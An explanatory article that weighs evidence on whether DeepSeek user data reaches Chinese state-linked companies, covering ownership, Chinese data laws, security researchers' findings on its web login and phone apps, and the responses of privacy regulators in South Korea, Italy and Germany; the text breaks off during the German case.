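# DeepSeek user data and Chinese state-linked companies: what researchers and regulators found

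## What DeepSeek collects, and what a link to the Chinese state could mean

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who made a fortune with the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones but took far less computing power to build. Within days, its free chatbot was the most downloaded app in the United States. Privacy regulators in several countries then began asking where users' data went, and governments from Taiwan to Australia told their staff to stop using DeepSeek.

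Much of the alarm concerned "links to the Chinese state", a phrase that covers several different things. If an office worker in Seoul pastes a confidential supply contract into the DeepSeek app and asks for a summary, the contract might end up on a server in China, another company might get a copy, and the Chinese police might be able to ask for it or might already have done so. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because confirming one often doesn't settle the others.

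### What leaves the phone

DeepSeek's privacy policy in force in January 2025 listed the data that users provided: email address, phone number, date of birth, chat history, and everything they typed, said or uploaded to the chatbot. It also listed data that DeepSeek collected automatically, including device model, operating system, IP address, system language and "keystroke patterns or rhythms", meaning the timing of a person's typing. The policy allowed DeepSeek to use this data to improve its models. DeepSeek could also share the data with service providers and companies in its own group, and with public authorities where it believed the law required this.

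DeepSeek acknowledged in the policy that it stores the data on servers in the People's Republic of China, Tau (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*. A revision of 14 February 2025 dropped the keystroke patterns but kept the storage in China. The keystrokes had drawn a lot of press attention, but for the worker in Seoul they matter less than the sensitive contract, which DeepSeek receives under either version.

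DeepSeek has to receive the contract to answer a question about it. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and to answer a prompt a computer must run the text through them. Whoever operates that computer can read the text. Encryption protects the contract from eavesdroppers between Seoul and the server, but not from DeepSeek, which operates the server for its app.

DeepSeek also publishes its weights for anyone to download, so the privacy of a prompt depends on who runs the model, which may not be DeepSeek. If the worker's employer installs the weights on a machine in its own office, the contract goes to that machine and DeepSeek never sees it. The weights cannot send data by themselves; only the software around them can, and the employer chooses that software. If the employer instead rents the model from a cloud company, the contract goes to that company, which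 may or may not be better for privacy. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three big Chinese phone operators, all put DeepSeek's models into their own cloud services, according to Cao, in *China’s 3 big telecoms operators rush to integrate DeepSeek models*. A customer who uses the model there gives the prompt to a state-owned company without DeepSeek playing any part.

### Five claims about the same prompt

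Critics of the DeepSeek service have made at least five claims, and press reports often slide from one to another. For the contract from Seoul they look like this:

- DeepSeek stores the contract in China. The company's own policy is sufficient evidence, since DeepSeek has no reason to admit this falsely.
- DeepSeek passes the contract to a private Chinese company. Showing this takes a recording of the app's network traffic, or an admission by DeepSeek. The recording has to show the text of the prompt and not merely details of the phone. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reported a transfer of prompts in April 2025, to the cloud company Volcano Engine. One would also want to know whether the recipient may use the text for its own ends or only holds it on DeepSeek's instructions.
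- DeepSeek passes the contract to a state-owned company. The same kind of recording is necessary, plus proof of who owns the recipient. Computer code that could contact China Mobile, which security researchers found in DeepSeek's web login page, establishes a possible route. It does not establish that anything travelled along it, and login details are in any case not prompts.
- The Chinese state could lawfully demand the contract. Here the evidence is legal: statutes, and the way officials apply them. No test on a phone in Seoul bears on it.
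- The Chinese state has obtained the contract. This would take something like a leaked order, testimony from a DeepSeek employee, a disclosure by an intelligence service, or a Chinese case file that quotes the text.

The police can ask DeepSeek directly for the contract, which it already has, so the state can get it without a transfer to a state-owned company. A traffic recording that shows no transfers to state-linked companies therefore would not show that the state lacks access. Proof that a private cloud company holds the text would also not establish whether any official has ever asked for it.

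Chinese law requires people who help the intelligence services to keep that help secret, so if the Chinese state had accessed DeepSeek users' data, there would probably be no public trace. The lack of a trace is therefore only weak evidence that the state hasn't accessed the data, and is not evidence that access occurred.

### Who owns the companies

China Mobile is the clearest case of state ownership among the companies involved. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes its parent company as "directly owned and controlled by SASAC", the commission through which China's central government holds its shares in large enterprises. In 2019 the US Federal Communications Commission unanimously refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States. Tau reports that the commission cited "substantial" national security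 concerns about the company's links with the Chinese state. In 2021 the Biden administration restricted American investment in China Mobile after the Pentagon linked it to the Chinese military.

Both measures concern what Beijing could make China Mobile do, and neither rests on a public finding that the company handed over a particular customer's data. Despite the "military" label, the Pentagon cites only state ownership as grounds for its 2026 listing of China Mobile, whereas it alleges that the internet company Tencent is indirectly affiliated with the People's Liberation Army.

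ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is privately owned. It says global investors hold about 60 per cent, and its founders and employees hold the rest in roughly equal parts. In 2021 an entity under three state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, and gained the right to name one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the arrangement serves Chinese licensing rules and does not affect its business abroad. Calling ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, "state-owned" is wrong, but "state-linked" is defensible if it refers to the 1 per cent stake in an affiliated company or to the legal duties that every Chinese company has.

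DeepSeek's ownership changed considerably in 2026. In April, before any outside investor came in, founder Liang Wenfeng's effective stake was 84.3 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7 billion) in June. Liang was the largest backer, personally putting in around 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. Earlier rumours had suggested that a state fund for the chip industry would lead the round.

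Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg that a different state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, did invest. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholders through Chinese company registers, put the fund's stake at only 0.28 per cent in August, compared with 81.6 per cent for Liang.

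The second round brought in much more state money. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* used registry records to show that China Mobile and China Telecom had invested in a partnership that now owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's capital, giving it an indirect stake of roughly 1.3 per cent in DeepSeek. State investors provided about 27 per cent of the round, compared with 2 per cent in June, according to figures that 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) took from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. On those numbers, the state owns somewhere near 5 per cent of the whole company.

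The founder, Liang, kept control after the deal. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that Liang holds 99 per cent of the company that serves as the partnership's managing partner. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his direct and indirect holdings after the deal at about 67.4 per cent.

DeepSeek is not a state-owned company, though since November 2026 it has had state-owned companies among its indirect shareholders. China Mobile is connected to it in two separate ways, through code in a login page in early 2025 and through a small investment nearly two years later. The investment is not evidence about the code. A stake this small, in a partnership that Liang controls, also gives China Mobile no evident way to read a contract that someone in Seoul pasted into the app.

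The Pentagon's June 2026 list of Chinese military companies includes Tencent and the battery maker CATL, two of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, but not DeepSeek itself or ByteDance. Absence from the list is weak evidence that a company has no ties to the Chinese military, because the Pentagon names only companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and meet its other criteria.

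Other parts of the US government seem to take a harsher view. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, the year before. The Commerce Department had not published the listing, and sources said it was delaying to avoid friction with Beijing. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. This allegation is serious but broad. A company can supply an army with software without giving it foreign customers' files, so each claim would need separate proof.

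### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Ownership matters less if the state can compel a private company to cooperate. Critics who think it can usually begin with Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help.

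The Data Security Law of 2021 gets less attention but is more relevant here. Under Article 35, police and state security bodies that need data to protect national security or investigate crime must complete "strict approval" procedures, and the organisations concerned "shall cooperate". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the managers responsible also face fines.

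Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 compels. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of China's security services, argued on the legal site Lawfare in 2017 that it created affirmative duties for companies, whereas earlier security laws had been mostly defensive. In 2019, Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, argued that a statute's safeguards protect a company only if some institution will enforce them against the security services, and that in China the courts answer to the Communist Party.

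The best-known argument for the narrow reading comes from Jihong Chen and Jianwei Fang, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, in a declaration that the telecoms company Huawei filed with American regulators in 2018. They stressed the words "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. They argued that nothing in Chinese law authorises the state to order a manufacturer to plant spyware in its equipment. Huawei paid for the opinion, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make it wrong.

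Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, who has no such client, also thinks critics read too much into Article 7. In a 2024 essay, Daum treated it as a general statement of duty rather than a detailed power to seize things. Daum did not find this reassuring for users, because the Chinese state's leverage over companies doesn't depend on that one article.

The dispute over Article 7 may be a distraction in DeepSeek's case. The Huawei declaration was about secret changes to equipment, and even if all of it is correct, it doesn't address Article 35. The contract from Seoul is ordinary data on a Chinese company's servers. If a state security bureau decided that it needed the text for a national security matter and completed the approval, DeepSeek would be legally required to cooperate. Police in South Korea and the United States can also compel companies to produce data, but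 critics say China lacks an independent court that DeepSeek or the user could ask to stop the demand. Article 35 does not mention a judge.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, rejected the suspicion in February 2025. He said that Beijing protects data privacy in accordance with the law, and that it has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never will. His denial covers only illegal collection and storage. A demand under Article 35 would be legal in China, so his statement could be true even if a security bureau had the contract.

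Foreign authorities would have trouble finding out who had opened the contract. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese government's approval. A judge in Seoul who wanted DeepSeek's server records would therefore need approval from the same government suspected of accessing the data.

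## What security researchers found in DeepSeek's website and apps

Outside researchers can examine the code that DeepSeek sends to users' browsers and phones, though they cannot inspect its servers. In February 2025, three security companies published their findings on DeepSeek's login page, iPhone app and Android app.

### The China Mobile code in the login page

Feroot Security, a Canadian company, examined the web version of DeepSeek. When a user logged in, the page downloaded and ran a heavily obfuscated script, meaning its code had been made hard for people to read. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, used AI software to decipher parts of it, according to the ABC News report *DeepSeek coding has the capability to transfer users' data directly* (Katersky, Morris and colleagues, 2025). Feroot concluded that the script collected enough detail about the user's device to recognise it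 later, a technique called device fingerprinting. The script also contained links to CMPassport.com, the domain of China Mobile's identity system.

Feroot gave its findings to the Associated Press, which asked Serge Egelman of UC Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary to check them. The two academics analysed the code independently and also found the links to China Mobile. Their check was useful because an AI tool had done some of the deciphering. But neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data reach China Mobile when they logged in from North America, Tau reported, and none of them analysed the phone apps.

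Tsarynny and Reardon drew different conclusions from the same code. Tsarynny told AP, "It's hard to believe that something like this was accidental." ABC's story went further, beginning with the claim that DeepSeek could send user data "directly to the Chinese government". A former Homeland Security official told the network that a back door had been found and opened. Reardon concluded only that China Mobile was "somehow involved in registering for DeepSeek", and that the code probably sends data for some users or some login methods.

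Reardon's reading fits the evidence better. Nobody had watched data go through the supposed back door, as Feroot acknowledged in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025). Feroot sells web security products, so it profits when people worry about code in login pages, and its announcement ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration and see what is "really running" on their own websites. But Reardon and Egelman also confirmed that the links exist, so that finding doesn't depend on Feroot's word.

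ABC also reported Tsarynny's view that the fingerprint could track a user's activity across the whole web. A fingerprint alone can't do that, because it lets a company recognise the same browser only on sites that run the company's script or share their data with it. Neither DeepSeek nor China Mobile responded to questions from AP or ABC, so reporters had no official account of the code's purpose.

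### Carrier login as an ordinary explanation

There is a mundane reason for a Chinese login page to contact a phone operator. Chinese operators sell a sign-in service that replaces the password with the user's phone number. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *An Attack to One-Tap Authentication Services in Cellular Networks*, describe how this carrier login works:

1. The user opens an app or website on a phone that is using mobile data.
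2. The phone's request passes through the operator's gateway. The operator knows which SIM card the request came from, and therefore which phone number.
3. The app displays the number with some digits masked, and the user taps a button to agree.
4. The operator confirms the number to the company that runs the app, which signs the user in or creates an account.

This takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 16 for typing in a code from a text message. The service also appeals to Chinese companies because many have to follow real-name rules and turn away customers who won't give a mobile number, according to *Mobile Authentication* (2017), a case study of China Mobile's service by GSMA, the phone operators' trade association.

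The service was already widely used before DeepSeek existed. In its 2019 slide presentation *Intelligent Connectivity*, China Mobile counted more than 3,300 apps that used its version, including 82 of the 200 most popular. It reported over 200 million daily users, and its customers included the payment app Alipay, the shopping site JD.com and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. When Cui and colleagues tested popular apps, 73 of 100 on Android and 60 of 90 on iPhones supported carrier login from Chinese operators. They note that websites can also use it.

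The domain that Feroot flagged also appears in ordinary programming instructions. In its manual *Android SDK integration*, Alibaba Cloud tells developers adding phone-number login to their apps that they must include an address on the CMPassport domain. The manual covers Android apps rather than web pages and has nothing to do with DeepSeek. Still, it makes a CMPassport link in Chinese login code unsurprising, much like a Google address on a page that offers "Sign in with Google".

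If DeepSeek's page uses carrier login, then when a student in Guangzhou opens the website on a phone using China Mobile data, the browser contacts China Mobile, which confirms the student's number. China Mobile learns that this subscriber is signing in to DeepSeek, and when. That information has commercial value, and GSMA lists "rich insights into their customers' interests" among the benefits to the operator. But China Mobile already carries the student's internet traffic, so it could usually tell that the phone was contacting DeepSeek even without carrier login. Carrier login doesn't give it the student's prompts.

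When someone in Toronto signs in by email on a laptop, their traffic doesn't pass through China Mobile's gateway, and China Mobile has no phone number to confirm. The page may still include the carrier login code, because sending every visitor the same page is simpler, but an email login doesn't need it. A researcher in Toronto would then find links to China Mobile but no data transfer, which is what Feroot and the academics found.

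This explanation is an inference that fits the evidence, but none of the researchers who examined DeepSeek's code confirmed that the links belong to carrier login. Feroot came close, saying that the code might be part of the login process for some users.

Carrier login also doesn't explain the fingerprinting, because an operator that can identify the SIM card doesn't need a detailed profile of the device. The fingerprinting may serve a separate purpose, such as blocking fake accounts. AP noted that technology companies around the world use it for security and advertising. The obfuscation is weak evidence either way, since companies often scramble login code to hinder bots and copycats.

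AP, ABC and Feroot's announcement mention only China Mobile, but a carrier login system for the general public would normally have to serve customers of China Unicom and China Telecom too. Alibaba Cloud, for example, gives developers a China Unicom address alongside the China Mobile one. Perhaps the script also had links to other carriers, and the researchers singled out the one that the United States had sanctioned. If it had no such links, the carrier login explanation would be somewhat less convincing.

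A researcher could settle most of this with a fairly simple experiment, by recording the browser's traffic while logging in to DeepSeek from China on a China Mobile SIM card, then again from abroad with a foreign connection and an email address. If requests to China Mobile appeared only in the first recording, they would probably be for carrier login. If they appeared in the second, carrier login would not explain them, and their contents would matter most. Even if they contained only a device fingerprint from a user in Toronto, a state-owned company would be receiving foreign users' data.

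Feroot and the academics detected no data transmission in the foreign logins they tested, though a few logins aren't enough to rule it out for every user. A comparable test of Chinese logins is missing. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek is "a profound threat" to national security and privacy*, a later US congressional report repeated Feroot's finding but acknowledged that the extent of data transmission "remains unconfirmed". It is unclear whether DeepSeek has since removed the code.

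### What the iPhone app sent, and to whom

Code in a web page may never run. It may be left over from an old version, come bundled with a purchased component, or run only under conditions that most users never meet. A traffic recording is stronger evidence because it shows that a particular device sent data to a particular address. The day after the AP story, the Chicago company NowSecure published a study based on traffic recordings.

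NowSecure ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and inspected the traffic. It also used a tool called Frida to intercept the app's internal operations and see what data the app was encrypting. The study lists the addresses that the app contacted. The main recipients were:

| Recipient | Encrypted connection? | What the app sent |
|---|---|---|
| fengkongcloud.com (owner not named in the study) | No | Language setting, operating system and other device details, then a larger device profile that was partly encrypted |
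| Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business | Yes | Device registration, session and performance data, including details useful for fingerprinting |
| Intercom, an American customer-messaging company | Yes | Display settings, such as colour scheme, text direction and whether the screen reader was on |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Logins, chat requests and chat history, judging by the names of the addresses |

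The app sent some data without encryption and some data to ByteDance, but these are separate findings. NowSecure's unencrypted examples went to fengkongcloud.com. The name means roughly "risk-control cloud" in Chinese, which suggests a fraud-screening service. Every address for ByteDance's Volcano Engine on NowSecure's list uses an encrypted connection.

DeepSeek's iPhone app sent device details without encryption. Apple's phones normally stop apps from doing this, but DeepSeek had switched the protection off for the whole app. Anyone with access to a network along the way could read the details, and an active attacker could alter them. NowSecure gave the example of Salt Typhoon, a China-based hacking group that broke into American internet providers in 2024. Hackers with that kind of access could collect the data without DeepSeek's help, but based on NowSecure's evidence, they would get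 information about phones and not the text of anyone's prompts.

NowSecure warns in its summary that sensitive data, "including prompt data", is at risk, and that user data goes to servers under ByteDance's control. But the chat requests in its list of addresses go to DeepSeek's own domain. The study therefore shows that device data went to ByteDance, a private Chinese company, but not that prompts did.

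It doesn't rule this out either, because a recording made on a phone shows only where data goes first. Once the Seoul office worker's confidential contract reaches DeepSeek, DeepSeek can forward it to anyone without any sign of this on the worker's phone. South Korea's privacy regulator later reported that prompts had gone to Volcano Engine.

The location of the first server that receives user data doesn't reliably show where the data ends up. When NowSecure looked up one of the Volcano Engine addresses, it led to a server in the United States on the network of Level 3, an American telecoms company. ByteDance could still process the data in China or read it from there. The American address isn't evidence of concealment, since companies routinely use nearby servers to make their apps faster.

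NowSecure also couldn't tell what ByteDance was allowed to do with the data. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, that DeepSeek might just be using ByteDance's cloud service, or the two companies might be sharing more than that. A traffic recording can't show which is true, because the same data would go to the same address either way. The answer depends on the contract between the companies and on what ByteDance does with the data after it arrives.

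Device data can still be revealing without the text of the prompt. NowSecure gave the example of two people asking the same question about nanoparticles, one who looks like a student writing a research paper and another who might interest a spy because they are using the latest iPad on FirstNet, the network for American emergency services. The app also processed the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name. But NowSecure acknowledged that many apps collect data in this way. It also had a commercial interest, since it sells app screening to the kind of organisation it was urging to remove DeepSeek.

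Most of the remaining flaws were ones that could help thieves. The app used an outdated encryption method, Triple DES, and stored the key in its own code, where anyone who took the app apart could find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone, and an attacker who had the unlocked phone could do the same. These are bad security practices, but not evidence of a link to the Chinese state.

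### The Android app and later tests

A few days later SecurityScorecard, which sells assessments of companies' cyber risks, published a study of the Android app. Its researchers worked largely from the app's code, which they had converted back into readable form. *What You Need To Know About DeepSeek Security Issues and Vulnerabilities* lists encryption keys written into the app, passwords stored as plain text, and integration with ByteDance services. The app also asked for permission to use the phone's location.

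SecurityScorecard's study is weaker evidence than NowSecure's about who received data. It examined the likelihood that the app sent device details and records of user behaviour to ByteDance, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek's app contains serious privacy and security vulnerabilities*. The ByteDance components found in the code make such transfers plausible, and NowSecure's recording of the iPhone app makes them more plausible. SecurityScorecard also analysed some network traffic and found no known signs of malicious behaviour.

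The researchers also found that the app shuts itself down when it detects a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. This makes the app harder for outsiders to inspect. Banking apps and games often do the same to deter fraud and cheating, so it isn't proof that DeepSeek has something to hide.

SecurityScorecard's most quoted finding, of "undisclosed data transmissions" to Chinese state-linked entities, is also its vaguest. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the phrase. SecurityScorecard's own summary uses stronger wording, referring to concerns about data flowing to "state-owned entities and ByteDance", but the only recipient it names is ByteDance, which is privately owned. Other researchers can't check the claim about state-owned entities without the name of one that received data or a recording of data going there.

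In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published a broader inspection, covering five Chinese AI apps. It checked them against 15 indicators, including excessive permissions, data sharing and biometric data collection. Taipei Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek violated eight, the fewest of the five. Alibaba's Tongyi violated 11, ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao 10 each, and Baidu's Yiyan nine. Common violations included requesting location data and collecting screenshots.

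DeepSeek's data collection thus seems fairly typical of Chinese chatbots, though the comparison included no American ones. The totals don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the flaws from February. NowSecure had advised companies to test every new version of an app because apps change so quickly, and its own findings apply only to the version it tested.

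## What privacy regulators in South Korea, Italy and Germany decided

Security researchers can only observe the data leaving a phone or browser, but privacy regulators can ask a company what happens to it afterwards and threaten penalties if it doesn't answer. In 2025 South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to acknowledge that it had passed prompts to another company. Regulators in Italy and Berlin relied mostly on DeepSeek's own published statements, and based their decisions on European law rather than new findings about where data went.

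### South Korea: prompts sent to Volcano Engine

DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent it questions on 31 January. DeepSeek stopped offering new downloads on 15 February. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, Nam Seok, who headed the PIPC's investigation, described this as DeepSeek's own decision, though some press reports call it a ban. The Korea Times (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and that anyone could still use the website. The PIPC urged these users to keep personal information out of their prompts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

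That February, a PIPC official said that the regulator had "confirmed DeepSeek communicating with ByteDance", according to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek sent Korean user data to China's ByteDance* (2025). The PIPC gave details of the data on 24 April, when it published the results of its preliminary inspection. It found that between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. Volcano Engine, the ByteDance affiliate, had received the text of users' prompts and details of their devices, networks and apps.

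The PIPC had much better evidence than the security companies. NowSecure's recordings showed device data going to Volcano Engine, but not prompts. DeepSeek itself acknowledged the transfers to Volcano Engine, and Nam said the company had given the PIPC documentation on its overseas transfers during the inspection.

Accounts of the PIPC's announcement differ on how many companies received user data. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives three in China and one in the United States. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), which covered the PIPC's press briefing, also gives four. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), a regulatory news service's summary of the Korean-language statement, gives "four to five". Four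 is the more likely number. None of the three accounts names a recipient other than Volcano Engine or reports that any other company received prompts.

Radio Free Asia reported a PIPC estimate of about 1.5 million affected users, based on roughly 50,000 daily users over one month. The estimate appears to be 50,000 multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who opened the app every day as 30 people. The true number is probably well below 1.5 million.

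DeepSeek told the PIPC that it used Volcano Engine's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. It also said that the data would be used only to run and improve the service, not for marketing, and that Volcano Engine, though affiliated with ByteDance, was a separate legal entity with no connection to ByteDance's operations. The PIPC repeated the claim of separation in its statement but attributed it to DeepSeek, in wording that Radio Free Asia quotes as beginning "DeepSeek explained that". Legal separation is a weak safeguard in any case, since a parent company can control a legally distinct subsidiary.

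The PIPC replied that none of these purposes required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek then began blocking the transfers on 10 April (The Asia Business Daily gives 10 March, but Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily give April). The chatbot apparently kept working for existing users afterwards, which supports the PIPC's view. If Volcano Engine had been running the model, it would have needed the prompts, and blocking the transfers would have stopped the service.

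The April date also suggests that DeepSeek kept sending prompts to Volcano Engine for nearly two months after it suspended downloads. If the office worker in Seoul pasted the supply contract into the app in March, Volcano Engine may well have received a copy. A contract pasted in May should have gone only to DeepSeek, though still to a server in China.

### What the PIPC asked for, and what it got

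Nam said DeepSeek's fault was that it "failed to inform users or obtain permission" for sending their data to China. The PIPC did not object to data going to China as such, and Nam pointed out that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send Korean data abroad. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to tell people about such transfers and have a legal basis for them. DeepSeek had launched with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only, which left out how the company would destroy data and whom users could contact.

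During its inspection, the PIPC also found that DeepSeek used prompts to train its models and gave users no way to refuse until 17 March. DeepSeek barred children under 14 but didn't check users' ages. The PIPC also asked why the old privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data collected. DeepSeek answered that it had never collected them from users in any country, and had written the clause before deciding what data the service would gather. Nobody seems to have confirmed this independently.

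For clear violations, the PIPC issued "correction recommendations" that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, immediately destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine, and publish a Korean privacy policy. For less clear matters, such as general security and the appointment of a representative in South Korea, it recommended improvements.

A correction recommendation isn't binding at first, but it gains the force of a corrective order if the company accepts it within ten days. A company that accepts has 60 days to report what it has done. If DeepSeek had refused, the PIPC might have opened a formal investigation, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025).

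DeepSeek published a Korean policy on 28 April, and downloads resumed the same day. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a legal study of regulators' responses around the world, reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. The Asia Business Daily called the acceptance partial in *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

The PIPC promised at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, with a finding on DeepSeek's corrective measures. The PIPC issued this finding during the final round of a competition for the best examples of "proactive administration", so it evidently thought the case had gone well. But a competition entry is weak evidence that Volcano Engine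 erased every copy of the prompts, and a Korean inspector would struggle to verify that on servers in China.

### Italy: a ban based on a privacy policy

Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union. A company with an EU office normally deals with one lead regulator, in that office's country. DeepSeek had no EU office, so every national regulator could act separately. Christakis and Raj list inquiries, complaints or warnings in more than a dozen countries. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted fastest, issuing a ban two days after its first letter.

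On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. It also asked what data it had used to train its models. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

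In its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante said it had checked and found the app gone from Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked, and people who had registered earlier could log in. New registrations were restricted only because DeepSeek was reporting large-scale attacks on its service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was "unquestionably" offering the chatbot to people in Italy, which was enough to bring it under the GDPR.

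DeepSeek's position was weak because removing an app from a store doesn't amount to leaving a country if people there can still use the chatbot in a browser. Its reply also violated the GDPR's requirement that companies cooperate with regulators, because it didn't answer the Garante's main questions.

Most of the other violations were in the privacy policy. It was available only in English, did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, and lacked information people needed to exercise their rights. DeepSeek had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU.

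The Garante dealt with China in a single paragraph. It found, based on DeepSeek's own privacy policy, that the company stored users' data in China, and that this violated the GDPR's safeguards, "in particular Article 32". That article requires companies to protect data with security measures that match the risk. The Garante did not explain which measures were missing or why storage in China made the data insecure, and it did not report any test of DeepSeek's network traffic.

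Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, later wrote in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not specify where the company kept its data. His claim conflicts with the Garante's reading and the Associated Press's early February 2025 report, and is probably a mistake.

The Garante's order imposed a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's processing of data from people in Italy. The phrase comes from Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets regulators impose a "temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", and here it means that the ban has no end date. The case remained open. The Garante had acted urgently, and it opened a fuller investigation and reserved the right to reach a different decision at the end of it. If DeepSeek disobeyed the order, it would face fines and possible criminal penalties.

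The ban applies to DeepSeek, and the Garante did not order internet providers to block the website. Nor did it order Apple and Google to do anything, since DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app. Italians with accounts could therefore still reach the chatbot unless DeepSeek blocked them. Christakis and Raj found that the ban was still in force at the end of January 2026, and there seems to be no public sign that the Garante has lifted it since.

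The Garante had treated an American company similarly in March 2023, when it temporarily banned OpenAI's ChatGPT over poor information for users, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and missing age checks. OpenAI made changes, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. Apart from the finding on storage, which is about China, the complaints against DeepSeek would therefore apply to a careless chatbot company from any country.

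### Germany: the rules on sending data abroad

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, put China at the centre of her case. She relied on the part of the GDPR that governs transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. Apart from some narrow exceptions, a company can make such transfers in two ways:

- The European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision", a finding that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without special arrangements. China has no such decision.
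- Under Article 46, the company can provide "appropriate safeguards" itself, usually through a contract in which the recipient promises to follow European standards. People must also have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.

The second route is difficult in China's case because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. If DeepSeek's hosting company in China promised to keep a German user's prompts confidential, the promise would not bind the Chinese police, who can demand data under China's Data Security Law.

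On 6 May 2025 Kamp's office, known by its German initials BlnBDI, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. According to a report carried by The Edge Singapore, DeepSeek ignored the request. But BlnBDI says DeepSeek refused it and failed to show that the data had adequate protection, which suggests the two had some exchange.

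BlnBDI's evidence was similar to Italy's. In its press release of 27 June, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), BlnBDI cited DeepSeek's own website for the data the service collects, including all text entries, chat histories and uploaded files. It said that DeepSeek passes this data to "Chinese data processors" (companies that handle data on its behalf) and stores it in China. It did not name the processors or describe any technical test.

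Christakis argues that Berlin used the wrong rule. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says a transfer happens only when an organisation subject to the GDPR passes data to another organisation outside the EU. When someone in Munich types a prompt, it goes directly from their phone to DeepSeek, with no European company in between. The EDPB's first example describes almost exactly this situation, and the EDPB concludes that the transfer rules don't apply. DeepSeek would still have to follow the rest of the GDPR, including the security duty in Article 32 that the Garante used.

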